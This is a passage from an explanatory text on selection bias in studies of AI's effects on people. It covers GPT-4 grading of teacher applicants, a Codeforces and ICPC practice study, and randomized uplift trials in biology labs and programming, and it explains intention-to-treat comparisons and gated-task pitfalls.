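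Awuah and colleagues randomly assigned who gave the grade that counted for each of 697 applications: a person, a person who had seen a grade suggested by GPT-4, or GPT-4 alone. The assessors at the in-person stage didn't know which method had been used. Compared with human grading, GPT-4 alone led to 84% more offers and 73% more hires. Showing GPT-4's grade to human graders brought no significant improvement, and they overrode it in more than 80% of cases where they had first disagreed with it.

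Of the 697 applicants, 494 were invited and 247 attended, so 450 have no in-person result. Machine-learning researchers call this problem "selective labels". A label is the known outcome they use to check a prediction. Here the prediction is the grade, which also partly determines who gets a label. If the charity had relied only on human graders, it could not have found out whether the applicants those graders rejected would have done well.

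Random assignment solves this problem for one question, which is how many offers each method produces per application. As in the first worked contest, that comparison is fair because it includes every applicant.

GPT-4 may have produced more offers because it graded more generously, rather than because it was better at recognising talent. Its grades were higher on average than the human ones, and the threshold was 18 points for both, so GPT-4 probably sent more people to the in-person stage. Of those who attended, 77% received an offer, so inviting more people would produce more offers almost automatically. To use invented figures, if people had invited 50% of applicants and GPT-4 had invited 92%, GPT-4 would have produced 84% more offers without being any better at telling applicants apart. The actual invitation rate across the three groups was 71%, compared with about half in a typical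 year.

The charity may not care about the reason, since it leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates. But it might have filled them just as well by lowering the threshold for human graders.

Success rates among invited candidates have the opposite weakness, because a recruiter can raise them by inviting fewer people. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, randomised whether recruiters saw a report from an AI interview. Candidates shortlisted with the report passed a later human interview 17.5 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone (standard error 8.5). In a second experiment, which made the AI interview a compulsory part of real hiring, the gain was 20 points (standard error 11.8). Since 75% of invited candidates didn't complete the AI interview, some of the second gain could come from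 differences between candidates who were willing to take it and those who weren't.

The Ghanaian experiment has a feature that can separate good judgement from generosity. Awuah and colleagues had both a person and GPT-4 grade every application, whichever grade counted. For applications graded by people without AI help, this is when the charity could see how an applicant did in person:

| Grade of 18 or more from | Human grade counted | GPT-4's grade counted |
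|---|---|---|
| Both | Invited | Invited |
| The human grader only | Invited | Not invited |
| GPT-4 only | Not invited | Invited |
| Neither | Not invited | Not invited |

The graders disagreed about the applicants in the two middle rows. Comparing those whom only a human grader would have invited with those whom only GPT-4 would have invited shows which grader's extra choices were better. Half of those invited didn't attend, so their results are still missing, and good candidates may have stayed away because they had other offers.

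This comparison concerns the graders. Comparing applicants who used AI with those who didn't would reintroduce selection bias, and the size of that bias would depend on who graded the applications. In 60% of the applications, a detection tool classified at least one answer as AI-written. Human graders at first gave such answers much higher marks, but the gap halved as they learned to recognise them. GPT-4 didn't penalise them. An applicant could therefore gain more from writing with AI under one grader than under another, and more early in the season than late.

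Nobody met the applicants whom both graders scored below the 18-point threshold. This doesn't affect the choice between the two methods, but it leaves open whether the threshold is right and whether both graders overlook the same kind of good teacher. To find out, the charity would have to invite some of those applicants despite their scores.

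## Qualifying rounds that bar AI: the Codeforces and ICPC study

A contest can also forbid AI in its qualifying rounds, but AI may still influence who gets through because people practise with it beforehand. If relying on AI in practice leaves someone less skilled, a qualifier without AI should expose this, and the heavy AI users who pass will be people whom AI didn't harm or who were talented enough to pass anyway. Yao looked for this effect in competitive programming and concluded that such qualifiers separate people who let AI replace their practice from people who use it to practise better.

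### The platform, the finals and the practice pattern

Codeforces is a website where anyone can practise programming problems and enter rated contests several times a week. Nobody supervises the contestants. The site lets people use AI when they practise. It has forbidden AI during contests since September 2024 but can't check whether people comply.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for school students, hold supervised finals after several qualifying rounds. According to *FAIR* (2025), each ICPC team consists of three students from one university, who share a computer and have five hours to solve 8 to 12 problems. The rules Yao cites don't mention AI, but they exclude it by banning personal devices and outside help. Yao couldn't observe how strictly the qualifying rounds were supervised.

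The study follows 10,419 Codeforces users, of whom 2,480 appear on an ICPC or IOI finals roster. Yao groups users by the date of their first rated contest. "Pre-AI" users started in 2015–2018, and "AI-era" users started between the launch of GitHub Copilot in June 2021 and the end of 2024. Those who started between these two periods form a transition group.

Yao had no record of who used AI, so he inferred it from three features of people's practice: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Submitting working code from a chatbot would produce all three, but so would picking easier problems or reading a published solution first. Yao combined the three measures into a single "practice score" using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main pattern common to several measures.

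This pattern may not measure AI use. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more among AI-era users than among pre-AI users, but neither the AI-era nor the transition group changed abruptly when ChatGPT came out. AI-era users also solved just as many problems on the first attempt as transition users at the same stage of their careers, who had started before either tool existed. The gap between AI-era and pre-AI users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most. Yao therefore describes the shift as a change in practice and doesn't attribute it to AI.

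Yao also checked whether the score simply measures skill. Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users had slightly lower scores, so better programmers didn't look more like AI users.

### Losses on the open platform, gains in the final

Yao ran two main comparisons. In the first, Yao tested whether people with a higher practice score after ChatGPT's release gained less rating than others who started at the same rating. In the second, Yao tested whether ICPC finalists from 2023 to 2025 whose practice score had risen more were on teams that solved more problems.

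| Group | People | Practice measure | Outcome | Slope per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a finals roster | 5,283 | Score after ChatGPT | Change in Codeforces rating | −12.24 (*p* < 0.0001) |
| On a finals roster | 1,407 | Score after ChatGPT | Change in Codeforces rating | −2.41 (*p* = 0.58) |
| ICPC finalists, pre-AI | 144 | Change in score | Problems solved by the team | −0.048 (*p* = 0.30) |
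| ICPC finalists, AI-era | 67 | Change in score | Problems solved by the team | 0.142 (*p* = 0.055) |

The difference between the first two slopes is −9.82 (*p* = 0.048). Among people who weren't on a roster, a practice score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain 18 points smaller. The average gain across both groups was about 300 points.

Yao's headline figure for the ICPC is 0.190 (*p* = 0.028), the difference between the AI-era and pre-AI slopes. A quarter of that difference comes from the pre-AI finalists' slightly negative slope. The AI-era finalists' slope implies that a change in practice one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved. Their teams solved 4.8 problems on average.

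### Practice that AI replaces and practice that it supports

Yao explains these results with a model in which AI makes effort more productive but builds no skill without effort. "Substitute-users" let AI do the work and don't build the skill, while "complement-users" still make the effort and learn more with AI's help. Both kinds of user stay on Codeforces, which is open to everyone. The qualifying rounds eliminate the substitute-users, so AI-style practice is associated with better results among finalists.

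A qualifying round can reverse the apparent relationship between AI use and performance. Suppose people who practise without AI can solve five problems in a contest. Half of the heavy AI users let it replace practice and can solve two, and the other half use it for support and can solve six. Heavy users average four problems, one fewer than everyone else. A qualifier that requires four problems eliminates those who let AI replace practice, and the remaining heavy users average six, one more than everyone else.

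Experiments offer some support for the distinction. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial run by Anthropic, an AI company, in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned a new software library, some of them with a randomly assigned AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, the subgroups that left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%, while those that asked it for explanations averaged between 65% and 86%. Each subgroup had only two to seven members, and they chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may simply have asked better questions.

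The trial also raises a problem for Yao's measure. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions made many errors and fixed them themselves, while those who delegated everything made few or none. On Codeforces, the delegators would have had higher practice scores. If the score mainly reflects delegation, it is surprising that finalists whose scores rose did better. The seven averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI, which suggests that using AI this way was harmless, but not that it built extra skill.

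Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect of chatbot access on learning to code in two laboratory experiments. In exploratory analyses, students who had the chatbot solve exercises covered more topics but understood each less, while students who asked for explanations understood more. Access also helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. These results make it plausible that AI affects people differently, as Yao's explanation requires.

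### A uniform harm shrinks but keeps its sign

Selection could also produce part of Yao's pattern if AI-style practice harmed everyone equally. Let *x* be the amount of such practice, and suppose each unit costs everyone *d* points of skill:

```
skill            =  talent − d × x
qualifier score  =  skill + noise
final score      =  skill + new noise
```

Talent is unrelated to *x*. As in the earlier score model, talent and the qualifier's noise are normal with variances 1 and *v*, and *c* is the cut-off. A person qualifies if talent plus noise exceeds *c* + *d* × *x*. Practising with AI therefore increases the combined talent and luck a person needs to qualify, so heavy AI users who qualify are more talented than other finalists.

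By that model's truncated-normal formula, the mean talent of those who clear a bar *k* is *h*(*k*/τ)/τ, with τ = √(1 + *v*). One more unit of *x* raises the bar by *d*, so it raises the finalists' mean talent at a rate of *d* × *h*′(*k*/τ)/(1 + *v*), where *h*′ is the slope of *h*. It also lowers their skill directly by *d*. Adding the two effects gives

```
slope among finalists  =  −d × [ 1 − h′(k/τ) / (1 + v) ]
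```

For the normal distribution, *h*′ is always between 0 and 1, so the expression in brackets is too. The harm looks smaller among finalists than it is, but it can't disappear or turn into a benefit. The table gives the share of the harm that remains visible.

| People who qualify | No noise in the qualifier | Noise with a quarter of talent's variance | Noise with the same variance as talent |
|---|---|---|---|
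| 50% | 36% | 49% | 68% |
| 5% | 14% | 31% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 28% | 55% |

The first half of Yao's results is compatible with this. If 57% of the slope of −12.24 remained visible among people on rosters, their slope would be about −7.0. The 95% confidence interval for their slope runs from −10.91 to 6.08, which includes both −7.0 and zero. A uniform harm would produce negative slopes in both groups, as Yao argues, but the slope among people on rosters could be too small for this study to detect. The model fits this comparison only loosely, because some people on rosters had reached a final before Yao measured their practice.

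Under these assumptions, a uniform harm can't produce a positive slope among finalists. If the slope of 0.142 is real, at least one assumption must be wrong. Yao explains the slope by dropping the assumption that AI-style practice affects everyone equally.

Another possibility is that the final tests something that the qualifier tests less. For example, regional rounds may contain few very hard problems, so talent for them would matter more in the final. People who qualify despite practising in a harmful way must have some advantage that makes up for it. If that advantage helps more in the final, it can outweigh the harm there.

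To see when this happens, put both scores on a scale where a unit of AI-style practice costs *d* points. Let λ be the number of extra points a person can expect in the final for each extra point that talent and luck added to their qualifying score. The slope among finalists becomes

```
slope among finalists  =  −d × [ 1 − λ × h′ ]
```

The sign of the effect can reverse only if λ is greater than 1. When both rounds test the same skill, λ is 1/(1 + *v*), so the sign can't reverse. Suppose instead that a single unmeasured trait counts twice as much in the final as in the qualifier, and 5% of people qualify. If the noise in the qualifier has a quarter of the trait's variance, λ is 1.6 and a harm of *d* looks like a benefit of 0.38*d*. If the noise and the trait have the same variance, λ is 1 and a harm of *d* looks like a harm of 0.14*d*.

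The assumption of normal distributions matters too. If a few people had far more talent than the rest, the average talent of those above a bar could rise faster than the bar, which would also allow a reversal.

Rapid improvement, rather than AI, might also explain the finalists' slope, since people who are improving quickly solve more problems on the first attempt and do better in finals. The AI-era finalists had an average rating of only 1,338 before ChatGPT, compared with 2,268 for the pre-AI finalists, so many of them must have improved a great deal to reach the finals. When Yao adjusted for each person's rating growth, the difference between the AI-era and pre-AI slopes stayed at 0.190 (*p* = 0.038). This counts against the explanation, although ratings measure improvement imprecisely.

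### How firm the estimates are

The negative slope among people outside the rosters is the most stable result. It stays between about −12 and −16 when Yao changes how much practice a person needs to be included. But it shrinks to −2.89 (standard error 3.21) among stronger programmers, those whose highest rating was at least 1,800.

The slope is a less clear measure of unaided skill, because people can use AI in Codeforces contests. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI system reached a rating of 2,214 in simulated Codeforces contests, better than 98% of competitors. Someone who submitted such a system's answers could gain rating without learning anything. If the people with AI-style practice were doing this, their ratings would overstate their skill, so cheating doesn't easily explain why they gained less than others. But cheating could explain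 the difference between the two groups if people on rosters were better at using AI during contests, a possibility that Yao acknowledges.

The difference between the two groups is also fragile because exclusions were uneven. The study excluded users who did not stay active after ChatGPT's release or lacked the necessary ratings, which removed 43.3% of those on rosters and 33.5% of the others. Trimming the non-roster group, which kept more of its members, to allow for the largest bias this imbalance could cause gives a difference between −11.95 and −0.35.

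When Yao relaxed the activity requirement as far as possible, the slope was −7.47 (*p* = 0.040) among people on rosters, about half the −14.61 among the others. In this larger sample, AI-style practice does predict smaller gains among people who reached a final, and the ratio of the two slopes is close to what we would expect if the harm were uniform and the qualifier noisy.

If Yao's explanation is right, the difference between the groups should be greatest among people who started when AI was available, and it is. The difference is −1.17 for pre-AI users, −10.48 for the transition group and −36.86 (*p* = 0.044) for AI-era users. When Yao compared only AI-era users with similar starting ratings, the slope was −19.9 for those outside the rosters and +30.7 (*p* = 0.054) for those on them. This is the best evidence in the open contests for a reversal, which a uniform harm couldn't explain.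 However, the AI-era comparison includes only 260 people on rosters, and adjusting for how much people practised reduces the AI-era difference to −27.2 (*p* = 0.14).

The ICPC result depends on even fewer people. The activity filter removed 56% of the 1,026 finalists who competed in 2023 or later, mostly because they had practised too little on Codeforces in one of the periods Yao compares. People were included only if they had practised regularly in at least three of the last five full quarters before ChatGPT's release, so none of the 67 AI-era finalists learned to program with ChatGPT from the start.

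With looser filters, the difference between the AI-era and pre-AI slopes stays positive but falls to between 0.084 and 0.148, and none of those estimates is statistically significant. The *p*-value of 0.028 also depends on how Yao estimates the error, rising to 0.068 if he treats results from the same university as related and to 0.18 with a more conservative method for small samples. The same analysis of the IOI gives a positive but very uncertain result (*p* = 0.31). Yao concludes that the ICPC analysis establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, though with these *p*-values even the direction is tentative.

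Yao measured practice differently in the two settings, which could explain part of the contrast he describes as the same practice input having opposite signs. The loss on Codeforces is associated with a high practice score, and the gain in the ICPC with a rising one. When he used the change in score for Codeforces as well, the slopes were +2.6 outside the rosters and +2.3 on them, and neither differed clearly from zero. His model makes no prediction for that case, so these results don't refute it.

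### Data that would decide between the explanations

Yao's study gives good evidence that Codeforces users with this practice pattern gained slightly less rating than others who started at the same level. It gives weaker evidence that the association differs among people who reached a final. Yao acknowledges that he is inferring from these slopes that qualifying rounds removed the substitute-users, since nobody observed the removal. Absence from the rosters doesn't show that someone was removed, because many of the people absent may never have tried to qualify.

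The most useful addition would be data on the scores and earlier practice of everyone who entered the ICPC's qualifying rounds, including those who failed. Researchers could then check whether people with AI-style practice failed more often than others with the same starting rating. They could also give finalists new qualifier-style problems to distinguish between the explanations for a positive slope.

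| Explanation | Slope among all who enter the qualifier | Slope among finalists, in the final | Slope among finalists, on fresh qualifier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm to everyone, both rounds test the same skill | Negative | Negative but smaller | Negative but smaller |
| AI replaces practice for some and supports it for others | Negative if enough people let it replace practice | Positive | Positive |
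| Equal harm, and an unmeasured trait counts for more in the final | Negative | Positive | Negative but smaller |

Testing the second explanation also requires a record of how people used AI before they tried to qualify. Chat logs or data from code editors could distinguish requests for full solutions from requests for explanations, which the practice score can't do. An easier improvement would be to compare the submitted code with code that AI writes for the same problem. Lehmann and colleagues did this for 113 students in two programming courses, generating 50 ChatGPT solutions to each question and taking the closest match. This method would catch copied solutions but miss people who only asked for explanations.

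Even complete records from one contest would not show whether the qualifier only selects people or also changes how they practise. Someone who expects a test without AI may work harder at learning without it. Yao suggests studying contests that introduce or drop such a qualifier, because practice should change soon after the announcement if people are preparing for the test, but not if the qualifier only selects among people with fixed habits.

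## Randomized uplift studies with several steps

Yao had to infer AI use from practice records because nobody had assigned it. In a randomized uplift study, researchers randomly choose which participants get AI access. But many of these studies set several tasks or follow people for weeks, and the way researchers analyse the results can undo the benefit of randomization.

Because the draw does not depend on skill or any other trait, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. If everyone assigned to AI later does better on average than everyone assigned to work without it, the cause is either the assignment or chance. Comparing everyone by assigned group is called an intention-to-treat comparison, and it includes people who never opened the tool or who quit in the first week.

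Randomization also protects comparisons within groups that were fixed before assignment, such as people with a biology degree. If a group forms after assignment, and assignment can influence who belongs to it, comparing its members with and without AI has the same flaw as comparing finalists. Examples are the people who finished the first task, used the tool, or stayed to the end.

### How an analysis loses the protection

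Bias most often comes from analysing only the people who completed the study. Participants who struggle tend to leave, and if AI helps some of them stay, it looks less useful than it is, as in a contest with a cut-off. AI can also look more useful than it is, for example if able people leave the control group because they are annoyed at not getting AI. Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias, since one group may lose its strongest members and the other its weakest.

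If struggling members of a control group dropped out, the remaining group would be more skilled and have a higher average, so AI's apparent advantage would shrink. The direction of this bias is easy to get wrong. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, but write that the more skilled control group inflates the apparent effect of AI.

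A trial with several steps creates another temptation, which is to report success at step three only among people who passed step two. For each group,

```
P(pass step 3)  =  P(pass step 2) × P(pass step 3, given step 2)
```

Random assignment protects the comparison between groups for the first two quantities but not the last, because only the first two include everyone who was assigned.

Researchers make the same mistake when they compare quality scores for finished work only. Suppose 60 of 100 people finish a report without AI, and their reports average 70 points. With AI, 90 of 100 finish. The 60 who would have finished anyway average 75, and the other 30 hand in reports that score 50. Finished reports in the AI group average 66.7, so AI appears to lower quality by 3.3 points, although it made nobody's report worse. Grading whatever each person has at the deadline, finished or not, would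 avoid this mistake.

Some researchers also exclude people who ignored the tool, because they reason that AI can't have affected them. Suppose each group has 50 strong participants who score 80 and 50 weak ones who score 40, and AI has no effect. If 30 of the strong participants in the AI group never open the tool and the researcher drops them, the rest of that group averages 51.4, compared with 60 in the control group. If the 30 dropped participants are weak instead, the rest average 68.6. The control group contains similar people, but the researcher can't identify them because nobody in that group was given the tool.

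Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in the main analysis and estimating the effect on actual users as a check. In the simplest version, the researcher divides the difference in scores between the two full groups by the difference in the share of each group that used AI. If the AI group scores 6 points higher, and 80% of it used AI compared with 5% of the control group, the estimate is 6/0.75, or 8 points. This assumes that being assigned AI doesn't affect the scores of people whose AI use it doesn't change.

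### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which some tasks opened only after others. The trial tested whether large language models help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Random assignment gave 77 of them internet access and language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 internet access only. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

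The trial had two gates. The first was an exercise in measuring liquids. Many participants failed it at first, so on the second day the researchers lowered the standard for moving on. Anyone still stuck after ten days could start the next two tasks anyway, so this gate could only delay people's access to them. The second gate was stricter, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Molecular cloning, the other core task, didn't depend on cell culture.

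The table shows which participants each figure includes. Some of the counts were calculated from published percentages. The result for virus production after cell culture was calculated from those counts, and Hong and colleagues do not report that result themselves.

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Everyone assigned |
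| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | Everyone assigned |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | People who met the attendance rule |
| Succeeded at molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | Everyone assigned |
| Succeeded at virus production | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | Everyone assigned |
| Succeeded at virus production | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | People who had succeeded at cell culture |
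| Median attempts needed for cell culture | 3 | 4 | People who succeeded at it |

The main result, in the first row, keeps random assignment's protection against selection bias. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions stay in the denominators, and any outcome they hadn't achieved counts as a failure. This suits a yes-or-no outcome, since someone who quit in the second week did not complete the core tasks, even if they might have done so had they stayed.

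The main result is also very imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Only nine participants did, and one more in the AI group would have closed the gap. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with both a large drop in success and a doubling of it.

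Hong and colleagues pooled successes and failures from all five tasks in a model that allows for differences in skill and task difficulty. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but it includes everyone assigned, so selection at the gate doesn't bias it.

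The same statistical model that estimates a ratio of 1.42 per task estimates a ratio of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks. Compounding the per-task ratio over three tasks would give about 2.9, but this would count some of the benefit twice, because everyone who succeeded at virus production had already succeeded at cell culture. Both estimates concern AI models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since outperformed.

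### What happened at the second gate

Among everyone assigned, the AI group was 1.54 times as likely to succeed at virus production. Among those who had passed cell culture, the ratio was 1.23. The ratio for passing cell culture was 1.25, and multiplying it by 1.23 gives 1.54. About half of the AI group's advantage in virus production, in proportional terms, therefore came from more people passing cell culture.

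The figure of 1.23 doesn't measure how much AI helped with virus production. If AI kept nobody from passing cell culture, about 10 of the 53 people who passed with it would have failed without it. If those 10 were less skilled than the rest, 1.23 understates the help that AI gave the others. The AI group also tended to finish cell culture earlier, so even people who would have passed without AI may have had more time for virus production. Estimating the effect on those people, the always-advancers, from these counts requires further assumptions. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain even the protected ratio of 1.54 (95% interval 0.72 to 3.29).

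Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants' choice of tasks, the gates and the staggered release dates limit what can be concluded about individual tasks. This caution is right for AI's effect within a single task, but stricter than necessary for the figures that include everyone assigned. Those figures still give a fair estimate of how AI access changed a person's chance of succeeding at each task under the trial's rules. A policymaker who wants to know how many novices would get to the end, rather than where AI helped them, needs the figures that include everyone.

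### Attendance, attempts and partial progress

In cell culture, one result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the analysis was limited to people who met the attendance rule. The *p*-value was 0.059 with everyone included and 0.025 with only those people. Both values come from one-sided tests, which are used here to test only for a benefit.

The rule required people to use their assigned resources at least once and either attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeed at all five tasks. Counting success at all five tasks makes the outcome part of the definition, but at most nine people can have qualified that way, because only nine completed the three core tasks.

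The exclusions seem to have introduced little bias. They removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and 2 of those removed from each group had succeeded at cell culture. Removing similar numbers of mostly unsuccessful people raised both success rates and widened the gap between them from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points, but their ratio only rose from 1.25 to 1.28.

The significant result still depends on the exclusions, and Hong and colleagues rightly treat it as supporting evidence. Both *p*-values are well above the threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims about AI's effects.

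The evidence on speed is better. Over the 53 days analyzed, cell culture took the AI group 33.3 days on average and the internet group 39.3, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1). The comparison isn't restricted to people who succeeded, because those who tried until the end without success are counted as taking all 53 days. However, the calculation assumes that people who dropped out would have progressed like those who stayed.

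The number of attempts needed to succeed, like the solve times in NeuroGrid, is defined only for people who succeeded, so selection probably biases this comparison against AI too. The AI group's lower median is therefore mild evidence in AI's favour, even though random assignment doesn't remove the selection bias.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached, with zero for anyone who never started. For each step, they compared the share of everyone assigned to each group who got at least that far. This keeps random assignment's protection against selection bias and shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and for each task the estimated probability that AI access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%.

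The 21 leads aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task also counts as failing every later step. If AI only got more people to start and made no further difference, the AI group would still tend to lead at every step. More people in the AI group did start the tasks, so some of the later leads may come from that.

The trial's official halfway marks, called milestones, are less useful for tracking progress. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group reached the final goal but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four reached the goal without reaching the milestone first.

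### Splitting the AI group by how people used it

In Shen and Tamkin's trial of programmers, random assignment protects the comparison of quiz scores between the AI group and the others from selection bias. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations scored higher than people who delegated, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so selection could explain that difference.

The same pattern could appear if AI lowered everyone's score equally. Suppose half of the programmers would score 87% without AI and the other half 47%, which gives the control group's average of 67%. AI then lowers everyone's score by 17 points, which gives the AI group's average of 50%. If the stronger half asks for explanations and the weaker half delegates, the two subgroups average 70% and 30%. Both figures fall within the ranges that Shen and Tamkin found for the two kinds of use, even though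 asking for explanations made no difference to the scores in this example.

Comparing the people who asked for explanations with the whole control group doesn't help, because the control group includes people who would have delegated given the chance. Delegation may well harm learning, but to find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use the assistant, for example by giving some people an assistant that only explains and others one that also writes code.

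Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty in analyzing the amount of AI use. Total use in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. They report that people who used the models more did not perform better, and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and success.

The data are too weak for that. The estimated odds of success at cell culture were in fact 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who are stuck also have more to ask, so heavy users could do no better than light users even if every answer helped them.

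Traits that people had before the draw don't have this problem if researchers measure them in time. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect depended on earlier experience with biology or language models, or on a test of nonverbal reasoning. But they collected the "baseline" surveys in the fifth session and gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, when only 127 of the 153 participants took it. A few weeks with a chatbot are unlikely to change someone's reasoning score much. The 26 missing people are a bigger problem, because an analysis by reasoning score leaves them out, and many of them had probably quit.

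### Refusing to work without AI

Some people may be unwilling to work without AI, and the effect on a study depends on when they leave. Hong and colleagues accepted only people who agreed to be assigned to a group at random. Anyone who declined for fear of being put in the internet group never entered either group, so the comparison between the groups remains fair, though it doesn't describe the people who declined.

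This can still make a result misleading. Suppose AI makes half of all programmers 40% more productive, and that half refuses to join a study that might deny them AI. The other half gain 10% and agree to take part. The study will correctly find a 10% gain among its participants, but the average gain for all programmers is 25%. As more people depend on AI, such studies could increasingly recruit those who benefit from it least. The same bias can arise when a study randomizes individual tasks and lets programmers choose which ones to submit, since they may hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI.

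This selection happens at entry to the study and involves no cut-off or later task. If the same people joined and then quit on learning that they were in the control group, the two groups would no longer be comparable, and the result could be wrong even for the people who had enrolled. Researchers can reduce this kind of dropout by asking people before random assignment whether they would accept either group. But this turns some dropouts into refusals, so the study applies to fewer people.

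### What the guidance papers cover

Kelly and colleagues set out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. They recommend that researchers register exclusion rules in advance, track dropouts separately in each group, record why people withdraw, report every exclusion with a reason, and run the analysis with and without the exclusions.

Registration stops researchers from choosing exclusions that produce the result they want, but it doesn't remove any bias the exclusions themselves cause. One of the guidelines allows "performance-based thresholds" as a check on participants' quality. A threshold on a test taken before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison, but one that participants must meet while using their assigned tools is a qualifying round and can bias it.

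Another guideline advises researchers to plan subgroup analyses and lists both baseline skill and "AI usage patterns" as suitable ways to form subgroups. Unlike baseline skill, which exists in both groups before randomization, patterns of AI use arise only afterwards and only in the AI group, so there is no matching subgroup of controls.

Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested removing control participants who secretly use AI, or offering an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can confess without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data. Keeping these people makes the two groups' AI use more similar, which tends to hide some of AI's effect. Removing them can introduce bias, because people who cheat may be those who were struggling. In the study by Hong and colleagues, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use. The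 researchers kept all four in the main analysis and found that excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

Paskov and colleagues also mention reweighting the data when people drop out, which means giving more weight to the remaining participants who most resemble those who left. This can correct for differences the researchers recorded, such as education, but not for ones they didn't, such as how frustrated someone was.

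Neither paper deals directly with gated tasks, which people can attempt only after passing an earlier one. Such tasks are not mentioned in any of the 33 guidelines, or in the nine challenges and nine solutions that Paskov and colleagues list. The closest guidance is some experts' advice to measure performance on the parts of a long task, so that researchers still learn something when few people finish. This is good advice, but researchers who follow it must still decide whether to divide the number who pass each part by the number assigned or by the number who reached that part.

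Readers can make both calculations if a study publishes how many people it assigned to each group, and how many of them reached and passed each step. Hong and colleagues come close, with diagrams showing how many participants in each group succeeded at each step.

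## When studying only finalists or experts is sound

Researchers often have good reasons to study only finalists or experts. A company deciding whether to give its best analysts an AI tool doesn't need to know what the tool does for beginners. Whether selection biases the answer depends on the question and on whether AI could already have affected who was selected.

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction (predicting what would have happened if the world had been different). Estimating uplift is counterfactual prediction. Data on finalists alone may be enough to describe finalists or predict their performance even when it isn't enough to estimate uplift.

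### Giving AI to people who have already advanced

Suppose the organisers of the first worked contest, which had 400 entrants, bar AI from the first round. If the chances of advancing are the same as before, 120 skilled and 20 unskilled people reach the final. The organisers then give AI to 70 of these 140 finalists at random. On average, each half contains 60 skilled and 10 unskilled people.

This time AI helps in the final, raising a skilled finalist's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and an unskilled finalist's from 0.1 to 0.4. Of the 70 finalists with AI, 40 succeed, compared with 31 of the 70 without it. The difference of 12.9 percentage points is AI's true average effect on these finalists, because the cut-off came before the draw.

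The effect among finalists differs from the effect on all entrants. If all 400 entrants played the final, AI would raise the success rate by 20 points, from 30% to 50%, because unskilled people gain more from AI and more of them would be playing. The draw also can't show whether AI would have helped anyone qualify.

Randomly assigning AI among finalists gives a fair comparison even if some of them used AI to qualify, since those people are also split evenly on average. But allowing AI in the qualifier changes who reaches the final. In the original contest, 50 of the 190 finalists were unskilled, so random assignment among all 190 would give an average effect of 15.3 points. AI's effect on finalists therefore depends on the qualifier's rules as well as on the AI.

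### Choosing people for something in their past

Researchers can also choose people for a trait that was fixed before any AI use, such as a title won in 2019. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* gives a similar example from medicine. A database that covers only privately insured patients can still support a fair comparison of treatments, although the result may not apply to other patients. Keeping only patients who attend follow-up appointments is riskier, because the success of the treatment may affect who attends. Similarly, AI use may affect who reaches this year's final, but it could not have affected who won the 2019 title.

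Selecting people early doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if they later choose whether to use AI. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* uses a study of exercise and heart health to illustrate the problem. Health-conscious people are more likely to join the study and to exercise, while well-off people are more likely to join and to have healthy hearts. Among those who join, exercise and heart health can then be related even if exercise has no effect on the heart.

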